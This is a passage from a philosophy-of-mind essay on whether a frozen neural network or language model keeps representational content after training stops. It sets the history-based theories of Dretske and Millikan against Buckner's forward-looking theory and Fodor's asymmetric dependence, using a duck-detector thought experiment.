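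In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that a system has a "task function" when it produces some outcome robustly and the past consequences of that outcome have stabilised its tendency to produce it. Robustly means from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Evolution, learning from feedback and a contribution to the organism's own survival can all stabilise the tendency. On Shea's account, a state's content comes from the information, or the structural correspondence, that explains how the system managed to produce the outcome. The frozen copy can still recognise ducks from new angles and in new light, so its behaviour is as robust as before, and freezing doesn't remove the past feedback that stabilised it.

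On both accounts, a frozen model keeps its content because learning matters as part of an explanation, and that explanation remains true after the learning stops. A network that got the same weights through a freak accident would have no such explanation (philosophers discuss a similar case, a human duplicate called Swampman), but the frozen model got its weights through training.

### Buckner's dilemma

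A model's training history still exists after learning stops, but it may not determine what the model's states represent. Buckner argues that Dretske's theory can't both give states definite contents and leave enough room for error, whether it requires a perfect or an imperfect correlation during learning.

If the correlation must be perfect, a state is about whatever it was perfectly correlated with while the system was learning. This gives a fairly definite answer, but it means the state can misrepresent only after the system has left the environment in which it learned. Buckner thinks that real learning doesn't work like this. Learners make mistakes during training, and they often settle for an imperfect cue because a better one would take more effort. Some environments contain deceptive signals from the beginning. Freezing removes his further objection that learning goes on for life,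 but it doesn't solve these other problems. Even on pond one, D was never perfectly correlated with ducks. If the one other bird that set it off there looked like a duck, D was perfectly correlated with looking like a duck. Decoys look like ducks too, so D would not be misrepresenting when a decoy set it off.

If an imperfect correlation is enough, the detector could have been wrong about a bird even on pond one. But then too many contents qualify. Buckner imagines a bird with a state that controls its feeding movements and indicates, to different degrees, houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks. All of these correlated with reward to some extent, and he says reinforcement learning is sensitive only to such correlations. Nothing in the learning process then picks out one content. This brings back the disjunction problem and undermines the possibility of error, as Dretske had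 noticed.

Dretske's 1983 summary contains a partial reply. An engineer who calls a voltmeter reliable assumes that its spring won't break. Dretske calls such fixed background circumstances channel conditions, and he calculates the probabilities relative to them. The absence of decoys could be a channel condition on pond one, in which case D's sensitivity to decoys wouldn't count against its being about ducks. This makes the strict standard less demanding, but Dretske concedes that which circumstances are stable enough to count is partly a pragmatic matter. Someone who considered decoys a normal part of pond life would attribute a different content to D, given the same training.

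Millikan's approach offers a better reply. Even if learning responds only to correlations, only some of the correlated properties explain the learner's success. Pecking at small dark specks helped the bird only because most of them were flies, which fed it. The detector's predictions of quacking came true on pond one because the objects were ducks, not just because they looked like ducks. So we have a reason to prefer "duck" to "looks like a duck" even if nothing on pond one would have taught the network the difference. This reason helps less in choosing between "duck" and "thing that quacks", or between "fly" and "food".

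Researchers can also investigate a network's history in a way they can't with a bird's. If most of the training photographs showed ducks among reeds, researchers can train a new network on photographs without reeds and see whether a similar state develops. This may show which of the two properties the training depended on. It won't help if the properties always occurred together and no new data would show which one mattered in the original training.

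Another response is to accept that D is only about things that look like ducks. Buckner says that such modest contents are most plausible for simple components, such as edge detectors in early vision, and for animals with very inflexible learning, such as frogs. More ambitious contents seem to suit animals that are better at detecting and responding to their errors. The frozen copy is even less flexible than a frog, but this matters only if content depends on what a system can do now. On a history-based theory, the relevant flexibility is what the network had during training, which both copies share.

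### Can a function lapse?

Some functions do seem to disappear. The eyes of blind cave fish descend from eyes that could see, but it would be odd to say that they are still for seeing. Peter Godfrey-Smith deals with such cases in *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994) by defining a trait's functions as the effects that explain why selection has maintained it in the recent past.

On this view, a frozen model might lose its functions, because its training recedes into the past and no further selection among weights takes place. After long enough, D would have lost its function, like the cave fish's eyes, and would no longer be about anything, even though no weight had changed.

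The comparison with cave fish is misleading, however. Their eyes lost their function over many generations in which the fish kept reproducing but sight no longer helped them. A frozen model is more like a single fish. A fish's heart keeps its function as the fish ages, even though natural selection doesn't re-select it during the fish's life. If recency is measured in rounds of selection rather than days, the last rounds of training remain the most recent for as long as the model exists.

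Continued use might also maintain a function, since providers keep running models that customers find useful and withdraw others. But then an unchanged state could gain a new content. Suppose a collector buys pond two and wants to count ducks and decoys together. Everything on the pond is one or the other, so "yes" is always the answer she wants, and the frozen copy gives it for 92.5 of the 100 objects. She is satisfied and keeps it running for years. If her decision to keep it counts as recent selection, D may now mean "duck or decoy", and saying "yes" to a decoy, which used to be a mistake, would be correct. D would still mean "duck" in an archived copy with the same weights.

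A function could change in this way, since organs sometimes acquire new functions. But the collector's decision is a poor substitute for training. She keeps or deletes the whole network, including any parts that do nothing for her, whereas the backward pass calculates the effect of each weight on the loss. Godfrey-Smith's talk of selection also seems to require competition between versions of D, and there is none here. It is simpler to say that she has found a new use for a network whose states have kept their old functions. A provider that regularly compared many variants of a model and kept the best would be a harder case, but that process would be close to training by another method.

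### What does training make a language model's states about?

The duck detector's training involved correct answers about ducks and predictions of real quacking. A language model learns mostly from text, so its history might give its states a different kind of content. Even if those states keep their content after freezing, they may be about words rather than ducks.

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* defends an answer of this kind for one simple type of network. (Teleosemantics is the usual name for theories that explain content by function.) The Word2Vec algorithm trains a small network to predict missing words and produces a vector, or embedding, for each word in its vocabulary. Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's and concludes that embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for states that both describe something and direct behaviour. Embeddings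 describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. The embedding for "duck" might describe the word as one that occurs near "pond" and "quack", while directing the network to make those words more probable.

Mallory also argues that moving from one embedding to another corresponds to a change in what the embeddings represent. In Word2Vec, for example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as from "king" to "queen". On this account, however, such regularities would primarily be about how people use the words. Word2Vec gives each word a single vector, whatever sentence it is in. A modern language model computes many further states from the whole passage, so Mallory's conclusion doesn't automatically extend to them.

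*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that some language models have states that are about the world. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for this. A state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

The informational condition is easier to meet. People write about ducks partly because of what ducks are like, so text carries information about ducks. The route is indirect, but humans also rely on books and testimony to know about quarks and ancient cities. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts this point but doubts that training gives a model functions directed at particular things in the world.

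Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument for such functions on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Developers train the model to be accurate as well as helpful and harmless. They argue that if a state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, its success depends on how the world is. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière think predicting text may sometimes be enough, especially in restricted domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next move.

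Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think cameras or a body would be enough. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. This model would have far more information about the world than a language model has, but its training would still reward it only for predicting recordings. So the duck detector's access to photographs doesn't make D about ducks. If the detector's only task were to predict pixels, D might be about patterns of pixels. They see a stronger case in recent robot models, whose training connects perception and action with success at a task.

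*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies the same type of theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that before fine-tuning, a language model's states represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together. It argues that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in people's judgements of the model's outputs. The paper also holds that a system can have some kinds of competence concerning the world, including understanding, without having states directed at the world.

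For ordinary text prediction, the case that a model represents co-occurrence statistics rather than the world is fairly strong. The detector's prediction of quacking fails when the object is a decoy, but a language model can correctly predict a false sentence if people often write it, because the loss depends on which token comes next and not on whether the sentence is true. The fact that Paris is the capital of France may help explain why a model succeeds in predicting "Paris is the capital of France", but only because it leads people to write that sentence. Williams nevertheless regards it as a real empirical possibility that models trained on text represent the world, provided that they exploit a structural correspondence with it in performing their task.

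Board games are a special case because the rules and the list of moves together determine the position of every piece. If the list is accurate, so is any board position a model correctly derives from it. This makes it plausible that training selected for states that represent the board. It also makes board games a poor guide to whether models represent ducks and rainstorms, because people can write convincing falsehoods about those.

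The argument about human beliefs is less convincing for fine-tuning. People who rate a model's answers can reward only what they believe to be accurate, so if they all share a false belief, training will favour the false answer. But the teacher in Dretske's example also corrects the child according to the teacher's own beliefs about birds. If this dependence means that the model's states are about the raters' beliefs, then the child's states would seem to be about the teacher's beliefs, which is hard to accept. A defender of the argument could reply that the child also sees the birds. The child does have that extra information, but the teacher's approval still did much of the selecting.

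Some fine-tuning also uses programs to check answers to mathematical problems or to run code the model has written. Whether the code runs correctly doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it, so the states that such training selects are more plausibly about something other than opinion, though perhaps only about numbers and programs. A single model may therefore have states with several kinds of content, depending on which part of its training explains them. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that some of this content may be alien to us, because a model could track features of the world that help it predict text or earn reward but match no human concept.

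The choice between these contents affects how a frozen model goes out of date. Suppose all its training texts attribute a painting to Rembrandt, and ten years after the freeze historians discover that a pupil painted it. The model still answers "Rembrandt". If the state behind that answer is about the world, it was wrong from the start. If it is about what people believe, it was right at first and became wrong when the discovery changed their minds. If it is about the contexts in which words appear, it became inaccurate when people started writing the pupil's name beside the painting's title, unless only the training texts count, in which case it will always be accurate because those texts don't change.

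## If the ability to learn fixes content, what is left after freezing?

On history-based theories, a frozen model keeps its content because its training has already happened. Other theories ground content in a system's ability to keep learning, so freezing looks more serious for them. Dretske proposed such a theory in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", published between the two books discussed above. Buckner traces his own forward-looking theory to that paper, and recalls insisting to Dretske that his 1986 view was closer to right than his 1988 one.

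### New signs of the same thing

Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, sets out the paper's argument with long quotations. Dretske begins with natural signs. A ringing doorbell means someone is at the door, provided squirrels and woodpeckers don't ring doorbells. Something whose function is to indicate a condition can also mean that condition when it fails. A broken fuel gauge can wrongly point to "full" because its function is to show how much petrol is in the tank. Barry Loewer saw this account as a significant departure from Dretske's 1981 theory, but Slater thinks mainly the emphasis and vocabulary changed.

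People gave the fuel gauge its function, so Dretske looks for functions that nobody assigned. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so these bacteria swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet can draw them up to the surface, where they die. In that case, the magnetosomes misrepresent the direction of oxygen-free water if their function is to indicate it, but they misrepresent nothing if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field around them.

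Dretske accepts that magnetosomes help bacteria to avoid oxygen, but says they do it by indicating the magnetic field, and that nothing in the bacterium needs to indicate oxygen as well. So even if natural selection favoured magnetosomes because they led bacteria to safe water, he doesn't think this settles their function. He concludes that such simple organisms have no clear capacity for misrepresentation.

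The same difficulty arises for any state that might be about its immediate cause, or proximal stimulus, such as an image on the retina. A state with that content would almost never be wrong, so a theory that allows for error needs a reason to rule out that content.

Dretske finds the reason in learning. Suppose an animal has an inner state, R, that makes it run away, and at first only a flash of light, which is a sign of a predator, triggers R. If a tone regularly accompanies the flash, the animal learns to respond to the tone too, and later perhaps to a smell. R has not indicated the same stimulus throughout, but it has always indicated the predator, because each new stimulus was a sign of the predator when the animal learned to respond to it. Dretske concludes that R's function is to indicate the predator. If the tone triggers R when no predator is there, R misrepresents.

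R can't mean "flash or tone or smell", because there is no fixed set of stimuli for R to mean if the animal can keep learning new signs.

### When the list is closed

Once a network is frozen, its weights determine which of all possible images make D fire. Nobody could list all these images, but the set will never change. Dretske's argument therefore gives no reason to deny that D, in the frozen copy, just means that the input is one of these images. In the copy that can still learn, the set can change, so the argument still supports the claim that D means "duck" there.

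The variety of images that set D off doesn't show that D represents ducks. In his 1981 book, Dretske said that a state can be about a distant source because the system can extract the same information from physically different signals. The frozen copy can do this, since D fires for ducks seen from the front, from the side and in poor light. But D could still represent the list of signals that set it off, however long, rather than ducks.

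Dan Lloyd tried to explain representation without appealing to learning in his book *Simple Minds* (1989). Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, explains that Dretske's 1986 paper had combined several input channels with learning, and that Lloyd kept the channels and dropped the learning. Lloyd's example is Squint, a simple device with two light detectors whose fields of view overlap. An inner state fires only when both detectors do. One light in the overlap can cause this, and so can two lights, one in the rest of each field. If each region contains a light 1% of the time, independently of the others, there will be a light in the overlap 1% of the time, but lights in both of the other regions only 0.01% of the time. Lloyd says that the state represents the single event that is most probable given that the state has fired, which here is a light in the overlap.

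This gives definite content to a system that can't learn, but that content depends heavily on the system's surroundings. On pond two, ducks account for 47.5 of D's expected firings and decoys for 45, so Lloyd's rule favours "duck". If someone added three more decoys, the total for decoys would rise to 47.7, and D would be about decoys. If the presence of something duck-shaped counts as a single event, it is more probable than the presence of either a duck or a decoy. Aizawa objects that Lloyd's conditions assign counterintuitive contents, and this looks like an example.

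Slater argues that Dretske's own argument fails even for systems that can learn. It has two premises:

1. If a creature can learn, its state R has no time-invariant proximal meaning.
2. If R has no time-invariant proximal meaning, its function can't be to indicate a proximal stimulus.

"Time-invariant" could mean that R's proximal meaning cannot change. The first premise is then true, but the second is doubtful. Slater imagines a creature that could learn new signs but leads such a sheltered life that only one stimulus ever triggers R. She sees no reason why R couldn't have the function of indicating that stimulus. After all, what a doorbell means depends on who actually rings doorbells in the neighbourhood, not on who might. "Time-invariant" could also mean that the proximal meaning has not in fact changed. The second premise is then more plausible, but the first is false, because a creature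 may never use its ability to learn.

If "time-invariant" means "unable to change", the duck detector's two copies differ from the moment of freezing. If it means only that the list has not changed, the copies are alike when the first decoy appears, because training had repeatedly altered which images set off D before the developers made the copies. Dretske's argument would then support the content "duck" in both copies, but only by appealing to their history. Freezing therefore makes a difference only on the first reading, and on that reading Slater rejects the second premise.

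Slater also objects to Dretske's description of learning. He assumes that a creature learns to respond only to real signs of whatever R already indicates. She calls such a creature "The Perfect Learner" and points out that actual animals develop aversions to harmless foods with unfamiliar tastes and keep avoiding things that no longer signal danger. If an animal can learn misleading signs, its ability to learn doesn't guarantee that R keeps indicating the same distant thing. Networks have this problem too. If all the decoys on pond two happened to float near a jetty, the learning copy might learn to output "no" for anything near the jetty, including ducks.

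### What a state is on course to track

Dretske ruled out proximal contents because the list changes, and Buckner identifies the right content from the direction of that change.

Buckner thinks there are probably several kinds of content, and his forward-looking theory covers only one of them, Tier 3. Tier 1 content comes from natural selection and supports fairly inflexible behaviour. Tier 2 content comes from simple associative learning, like that of Dretske's rat. Tier 3 content comes from learning by prediction error, and there may be a Tier 4 that depends on language and social life. Buckner attributes these contents to whole animals, not to components such as edge detectors in the visual system. A system without Tier 3 content could still have content of a lower tier.

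His main example of Tier 3 learning is Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The model is a neural network that receives a stream of information from all the senses, already processed by other parts of the brain. It predicts the next state of the stream from the current one, compares the prediction with what arrives, and uses a backward pass to adjust its weights.

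The network's middle layer has fewer units than its input and output layers, so it can't store every pattern separately. This creates two opposing pressures. Learning makes the network's responses to similar patterns less alike when those patterns lead to different outcomes. Buckner illustrates this with William James, who could hardly tell claret from Burgundy until practice in predicting the labels made small differences in taste seem large. The shortage of units also favours treating different patterns as the same when they lead to the same outcomes. James thought that if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold, we would probably not distinguish coldness from wetness.

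Over time the network tends to settle on groups of features that reliably occur together, such as a duck's bill, feathers and quack. Once a state roughly tracks a group, corrections tend to make it track the group better, while a change in the wrong direction leads to more errors and so to more changes. Buckner describes these groups as attractors and says that for simple animals they mostly correspond to natural kinds.

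His definition uses four symbols:

- N is the representation, such as D.
- F is the combination of features that N indicates now.
- E is the environment.
- F+ is the property that N is on course to indicate better.

N's Tier 3 content is F+ if properly functioning error-correction learning makes it systematically likely that N will come to indicate F+ better in E, "if it is revised at all". On pond two, F is roughly the look of a duck. In the learning copy, F+ is the property of being a duck, provided that corrections are likely to make D a better indicator of ducks. D already means "duck" when the first decoy appears, because a state can have its forward-looking content before learning is complete, as long as it is close enough to the attractor.

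The result depends on the environment. On pond one, the objects that look like ducks are ducks, so prediction errors do little to make D track one property rather than the other, but on pond two, where there are decoys, they do more. Moving the learning copy from pond one to pond two could therefore make its content more specific before it has seen a decoy. Buckner could accept this because he defines content relative to E, but it is strange that D's content depends on decoys that have not yet affected the network.

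Correcting the network's predictions also may not change D. Suppose the network predicts a 50% chance of quacking from every duck-shaped object on pond two. Its loss is then −log 0.5, or about 0.69, each time. It can reduce this loss by distinguishing ducks from decoys, but D could remain a detector of duck-shaped things while G, the state that fires for shiny plastic, directly suppresses the prediction of quacking. The example stipulates that D itself changes. In a real network, researchers would have to continue training and see what happened, perhaps with several copies. Buckner says he welcomes questions about which revision is most likely as part of his research programme, but this means that nobody can determine D's content just from the fact that the network learns.

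### The frog, the child and the ravens

Frogs snap at flies, and also at small pellets that look like flies. Buckner says that if a frog can't change this behaviour however many pellets it swallows, it has no Tier 3 content, although it may have content of a simpler kind. His slogan is "fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents". Fodor had similarly contrasted frogs, which would keep going for pellets forever, with people, who sometimes swat at things that only look like flies but can recover from the mistake.

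When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to distinguish cats from tigers, so her present abilities might suggest that her concept covers cats, tigers, lions and perhaps dogs seen in the dark. Buckner argues that the concept already means "cat". This explains her mistake naturally, since she thought the tiger looked like a cat. Children like her also predictably learn to tell the two apart. A reviewer asked whether her concept might instead come to mean "tiger". Buckner replies that this depends on which revision is overwhelmingly more likely. The concept might also split in two, and he suggests that the answer could differ between ages three and five.

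The raven example comes from a dispute about whether animals understand that others can see. In a 2000 experiment, low-ranking chimpanzees tended to take food that a dominant chimpanzee couldn't see. Some researchers concluded that chimpanzees represent what others see. Others thought chimpanzees might only represent the other animal's line of gaze, the straight line from its eyes to an object. Buckner says that dozens of later experiments failed to settle the dispute.

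In 2016 he published an experiment on ravens with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber. Ravens hide food, and they do it faster when a competitor is watching. The researchers first taught ravens to look through a peephole at a person hiding food, which the birds could then steal. The ravens later hid food of their own under three conditions:

| Condition | Window | Peephole | Other raven |
|---|---|---|---|
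| Observed | Open | Not needed | Visible |
| Non-observed | Covered | Closed | Audible but not visible |
| Peephole | Covered | Open | Absent, with recorded sounds from a loudspeaker |

In the peephole condition, the ravens behaved as they did when another bird could see them, and differently than in the non-observed condition. They had never hidden food near an open peephole before and had no gaze to respond to. Buckner infers that they had learned to treat a bird in the open and a bird at a peephole as equivalent, because both can see where food is.

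Buckner also draws the stronger conclusion that the ravens' state was about seeing all along, even before they learned about peepholes. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a supporter of a history-based theory could say that the state was first about lines of gaze and acquired a broader content during the training with peepholes. Buckner can answer that only the hypothesis about seeing led researchers to expect the result, but a hypothesis about what ravens are able to learn would have led them to expect it too. He acknowledges that the raven experiment hasn't convinced every sceptic, though a similar one with chimpanzees had a similar outcome.

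Suppose someone could freeze a raven's brain connections after the peephole training and before the test. If the training had already made the two situations equivalent for the raven, it would presumably still treat an open peephole as a threat, but it couldn't learn a further sign of being seen, such as a mirror. Its behaviour in the test therefore depends on what it has learned, not on whether it can learn more. A sceptic might say that the frozen raven now represents only "line of gaze or open peephole", and no later learning could prove the sceptic wrong.

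### Can future learning determine present content?

Buckner answers three objections to the theory, and his answers bear on what a frozen model lacks.

One objection is that the theory is circular. It defines D's content by where error correction would lead, but it also counts D as in error when D fails to match that content. Buckner replies that the system can detect an error without knowing D's content. It only has to detect that a decoy doesn't quack, and it can do that using contents from Tiers 1 and 2, which don't depend on D's future.

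The same reply applies to the objection that the future would have to affect the present. The system calculates its error by comparing its current prediction with its current input, without any information about later revisions. It then tries a change, and changes that reduce errors tend to last.

The remaining objection is that if content is whatever correction leads to, every correction is right by definition. Buckner replies that an individual correction can be mistaken, and that a mistaken one will tend to cause further prediction errors. Content depends on the most likely stable result of many revisions, not on any particular one.

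These replies separate detecting a failed prediction from the tendency to revise. The missing quack shows that something has gone wrong, but not whether D was mistaken about a duck or about a duck-shaped thing. On Buckner's theory, the tendency to revise has to determine which. A frozen copy's predictions still fail when it meets a decoy, but it seems to have lost the tendency that would make those failures evidence of a mistake about ducks.

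The definition's reference to "properly functioning" learning also causes a difficulty. Without it, a damaged brain that drifted towards nonsense would acquire nonsensical contents. But something has to determine what counts as proper functioning, and the usual explanations of function appeal to past selection. If Buckner accepts one of them, his forward-looking theory also depends on the past, because past selection determines which learning counts in fixing what D means.

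### Two readings for the frozen copy

Buckner's paper doesn't discuss networks with frozen weights, so we have to infer from his definition whether they have representational content. The definition's last clause, "if it is revised at all", can be read in two ways.

On the lenient reading, D's content depends on how D would change if something revised it, even though nothing ever will in the frozen copy. The theory needs a clause of this kind because many representations never change again. For example, a child might never see another tiger, but her concept would still mean "cat". The learning copy shows how D would change, since it started from the same weights and went to the same pond. On this reading, D means "duck" in both copies, and both are wrong about the first decoy.

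But the lenient reading may give the frog Tier 3 content as well. If an engineer connected the frog's brain to a learning device, the state that causes its tongue movements might come to track flies. Buckner clearly doesn't want this possibility to count, so the revision can't come from just any mechanism someone might attach.

It also matters how the developers would resume training. With the old procedure, D's meaning would shift towards "duck". If they instead trained the copy for the collector who wants to count ducks and decoys together, it would shift towards "duck or decoy". We can choose the old procedure because it produced D, but then the frozen copy's forward-looking content depends on its past.

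The strict reading takes account of Buckner's note to this clause, where he says we shouldn't attribute contents that go beyond even an agent's future ability to discriminate. If agents are "constitutionally incapable" of improving when they get strong evidence of error, their contents should be no more ambitious than their best discriminations can support. The frozen copy can't improve, so its future abilities are the same as its present ones. On this reading, it loses the content "duck" unless it can already tell ducks from decoys.

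The modest content that fits D's responses is something like "looks like a duck". If all the ducks and decoys look like ducks, then D's 92.5 expected firings on pond two are all correct, and firing for a decoy is no longer a mistake. The frozen copy would still have some content and could still be wrong, for instance if it fired for a swan that looked nothing like a duck.

Because Buckner refers to an agent's best discriminations, the strict reading takes ambitious content away from a frozen model only where the model can't make the distinction even at its best. Suppose that D's 90% response rate for decoys is an average, and that in bright light at close range D fires for only 5% of them. The frozen copy can then tell ducks from decoys under good conditions, so "duck" doesn't go beyond its abilities. Its response to a distant decoy could be a mistake even though it will never learn from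 it. The same may be true of a frozen language model that gives the wrong capital of Australia in answer to a careless question but the right one when a user asks it to check, since its first answer doesn't show the limit of what it can discriminate.

The modest content that remains seems to belong to Tier 2 of Buckner's scheme, the kind that Dretske's rat acquires by simple learning. On the theory for that tier, content depends on history. As explained in the discussion of history-based theories, freezing wouldn't remove it.

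The strict reading has better support in the paper, because the note is Buckner's own explanation of the clause. The strict reading also fits his reason for attributing Tier 3 content, which is that doing so helps to predict how an animal will respond to evidence of its mistakes. If D means "duck" in the learning copy, we can predict that D will eventually stop firing for decoys. That prediction is false of the frozen copy, where "looks like a duck" accounts for everything D will do.

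Even so, it isn't obvious that the frozen copy is constitutionally incapable of improving. The frog has no mechanism for learning to tell flies from pellets, but the copy's weights can still be trained as well as before, and the developers have just stopped training them. Brains are also easier to change at some times than at others. Buckner describes how surprising events release acetylcholine, a chemical that briefly makes parts of the mammalian brain more plastic. People don't lose their concept of a duck when the acetylcholine subsides, so a model that updates its weights every night should presumably keep its Tier 3 content during the day.

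An archived model that nobody will train again looks more like the frog. But if the developers' plans matter, identical archived files could have different contents because one company intends to resume training and another doesn't. If it is enough that training could resume, whatever the plans, then hardly any frozen model is constitutionally incapable of learning, and the strict reading leads to the same conclusion as the lenient one. A defender of the strict reading needs to say whether the training procedure is part of the system whose abilities are in question.

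There is also a reason to doubt the principle behind the strict reading. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that objects may not have the colours we experience them as having. If so, our colour experiences are wrong in the same way every time. She argues that theories such as those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this. Her paper predates Buckner's, but the strict reading seems to have the same difficulty, because it treats an error a system could never correct as no error at all.

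Buckner could reply that his theory concerns the whole person, who can stop believing that tomatoes are red even if the tomatoes still look red. That may be a good defence of his view of people, but it doesn't help with the frozen copy, which has no other state that the evidence could lastingly change. If an uncorrectable error is possible, the copy's response to decoys might be one.

### Who supplies the correction?

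Buckner counts only some error-reducing processes as the right kind of learning. He excludes supervised training, in which an outside source, which he calls an oracle, indicates whether the network's answers are right. To do this, the oracle has to know what the network's states are supposed to be about, so a theory of content that relied on it would assume what it should explain.

Suppose a keeper watches the learning copy on pond two and marks each answer right or wrong. D's response to decoys could fall just as it does when the copy learns from failed predictions of quacking, and the final weights might be the same. But if the keeper shared the collector's interests and marked "yes" as right for decoys, D would learn to fire for both ducks and decoys. What D learns to respond to depends on what the keeper counts as right, so it can't explain how D is about ducks independently of anyone's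 interpretation.

The exclusion is harder to apply than this suggests. James learned to distinguish his wines by trying to predict their labels, which other people had written. A child usually learns that a tiger isn't a kitty because someone tells her. Buckner could say that a label or a parent's remark is just another input the learner tries to predict, so the learner detects the mismatch itself, whereas the keeper delivers a verdict from outside. A network could then learn from people's words as long as they were part of the input it was predicting.

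The first stage of training a language model comes close to this. The text supplies the right token, so nobody has to decide what any internal state should be about. Engineers call this self-supervised learning, and Buckner gives self-supervised networks as an example of the mechanisms he has in mind. But the training software, not the released model, computes the error and changes the weights. Later training on people's ratings looks more like the keeper's marks. On Buckner's theory, states shaped this way may still have content, but they can't owe their Tier 3 content to the ratings.

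Even where self-supervised training qualifies, it may not lead towards facts about the world. Consider again the frozen model that attributes a painting to Rembrandt. On the lenient reading, its content depends on what would happen if self-supervised training resumed. If historians had since shown that a pupil painted it, training on the new texts would lead the model to the pupil's name. Training would lead there just as reliably if a forged letter had fooled the historians and Rembrandt had painted it after all. Predictions of the pupil's name would keep matching new texts as long as nobody exposed the forgery. The state would therefore be on course to track what people write about the painting, even in the first case, where it might seem to have been about the true painter all along.

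## Must a system be able to detect its errors or change its mind?

Buckner's theory requires a system to detect failed predictions and to change lastingly because of them. Other philosophers have proposed conditions that may be easier for a frozen model to meet. In Jerry Fodor's theory, a state's content depends on which of its causal connections would survive without the others. Mark Bickhard, and more recently Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski, emphasise a system's ability to detect its own errors. Another proposal requires the ability to revise, but only for beliefs.

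### Shrews that look like mice

Fodor's theory is an answer to the disjunction problem. Suppose that mice set off a symbol in someone's mind, MOUSE, and that shrews sometimes do too. Fodor needs a reason to say that MOUSE means "mouse" and not "mouse or shrew". Cummins's *Covariance II* explains his solution, which is that shrews set off MOUSE only because mice do. Shrews look like mice, and that look sets off the symbol. Two conditionals express the idea:

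1. If mice didn't set off MOUSE, shrews wouldn't either. (True)
2. If shrews didn't set off MOUSE, mice wouldn't either. (False)

On Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence, MOUSE means "mouse" if it is a law that mice set it off and if anything else that sets it off, such as a shrew, does so only because mice do, and not the other way round. If MOUSE meant "mouse or shrew", neither connection would depend on the other in this one-way fashion.

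Cummins first says that the second conditional is false because he could learn to tell shrews from mice, after which only mice would set off the symbol. If that were the only reason, a frozen network that confused the two animals could never satisfy Fodor's condition.

But Fodor's condition doesn't require learning. He says the dependence must be synchronic, meaning that it must hold among the system's dispositions at a single time, however the system acquired them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories explains why he needs this restriction. Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell only because they already salivated at food, yet salivating isn't a thought about food. The test is whether breaking the connection with mice would break the connection with shrews at the same moment. Learning takes time, so the test can't require it. A frozen network has dispositions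 at each moment, just as a learning one does, and researchers can investigate them directly by copying the network, cutting a connection and running the copy.

### Asymmetric dependence with fixed weights

Suppose that D, the duck detector's internal state, responds only to a duck-like outline. If someone reshaped the decoys, only ducks would set off D. If a disease disfigured all the ducks, only decoys would. So when we change only the objects, neither connection depends on the other, and D seems to mean "duck or decoy". If D stopped responding to the outline, neither ducks nor decoys would set it off, so each connection depends on the other. Neither kind of change gives the one-way dependence that Fodor needs.

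Cummins finds the same problem with the mice. The first conditional is true if we imagine that the look of a mouse no longer sets off MOUSE. The second is false if we imagine that shrews no longer look like mice. He can't find one interpretation of both conditionals that gives Fodor's result. He admits he has no decisive objection to using a separate rule for each, but he thinks a theory with such complicated rules no longer explains why the symbol means "mouse".

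The ability to learn doesn't clearly help. The learning copy could learn to ignore decoys, but a trainer who cared only about decoys could teach it to ignore ducks. Cummins also suggests that finding out about shrews might just make people unsure whenever they see either animal. To get an asymmetry from learning, we would need a reason to prioritize learning in one direction, and Buckner's theory is roughly an attempt to provide one.

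A frozen network can do better if its wiring is a little richer. Suppose that D can fire in two ways. One route responds to the outline, which ducks and decoys share. The other responds to feather texture at close range, which only ducks have. Either route is enough to set off D. We can then ask what would happen if someone cut one or both of the routes:

| Route cut | Do ducks set off D? | Do decoys set off D? |
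|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Texture only | Yes | Yes |
| Outline only | Yes, at close range | No |
| Both | No | No |

Any cut that stops ducks from setting off D also stops decoys, but one cut stops only the decoys. This is an asymmetric dependence, and it uses the same rule for both conditionals. The network doesn't have to learn anything, because the cuts are only hypothetical, but it must already respond to some difference between ducks and decoys. A network with only the outline route resembles people before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, when everyone called both minerals "jade". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, neither mineral's connection with the word was more basic then, so Fodor's condition didn't pick out either one.

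Even in the network with two routes, the test doesn't show that D is about the animal rather than its outline or feathers. Both routes must be cut to stop ducks from setting off D, but the same is true of the property "has a duck's outline or a duck's feathers".

Other objections apply to both frozen and learning networks. Adams and Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that a well-placed electrode could trigger almost any brain state, whether or not dogs or mice could trigger it. Similarly, researchers can switch D on directly by editing a network's activations, and they could still do so if ducks never triggered it. Strictly, this cause of D doesn't depend on ducks triggering D, so D fails Fodor's condition.

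Cummins also describes a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews. Broomhilda has never seen a mouse and couldn't tell one from a shrew, but she knows that only mice work in the potion. Cummins thinks her symbol means "mouse", even though its connections to mice and to shrews are equally basic. A network would be in a similar position if its developers trained it on plastic decoys because they couldn't find enough real ducks. If its states are still about ducks, that is because of what the training was for, which freezing the weights doesn't change.

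### What a network needs to detect an error

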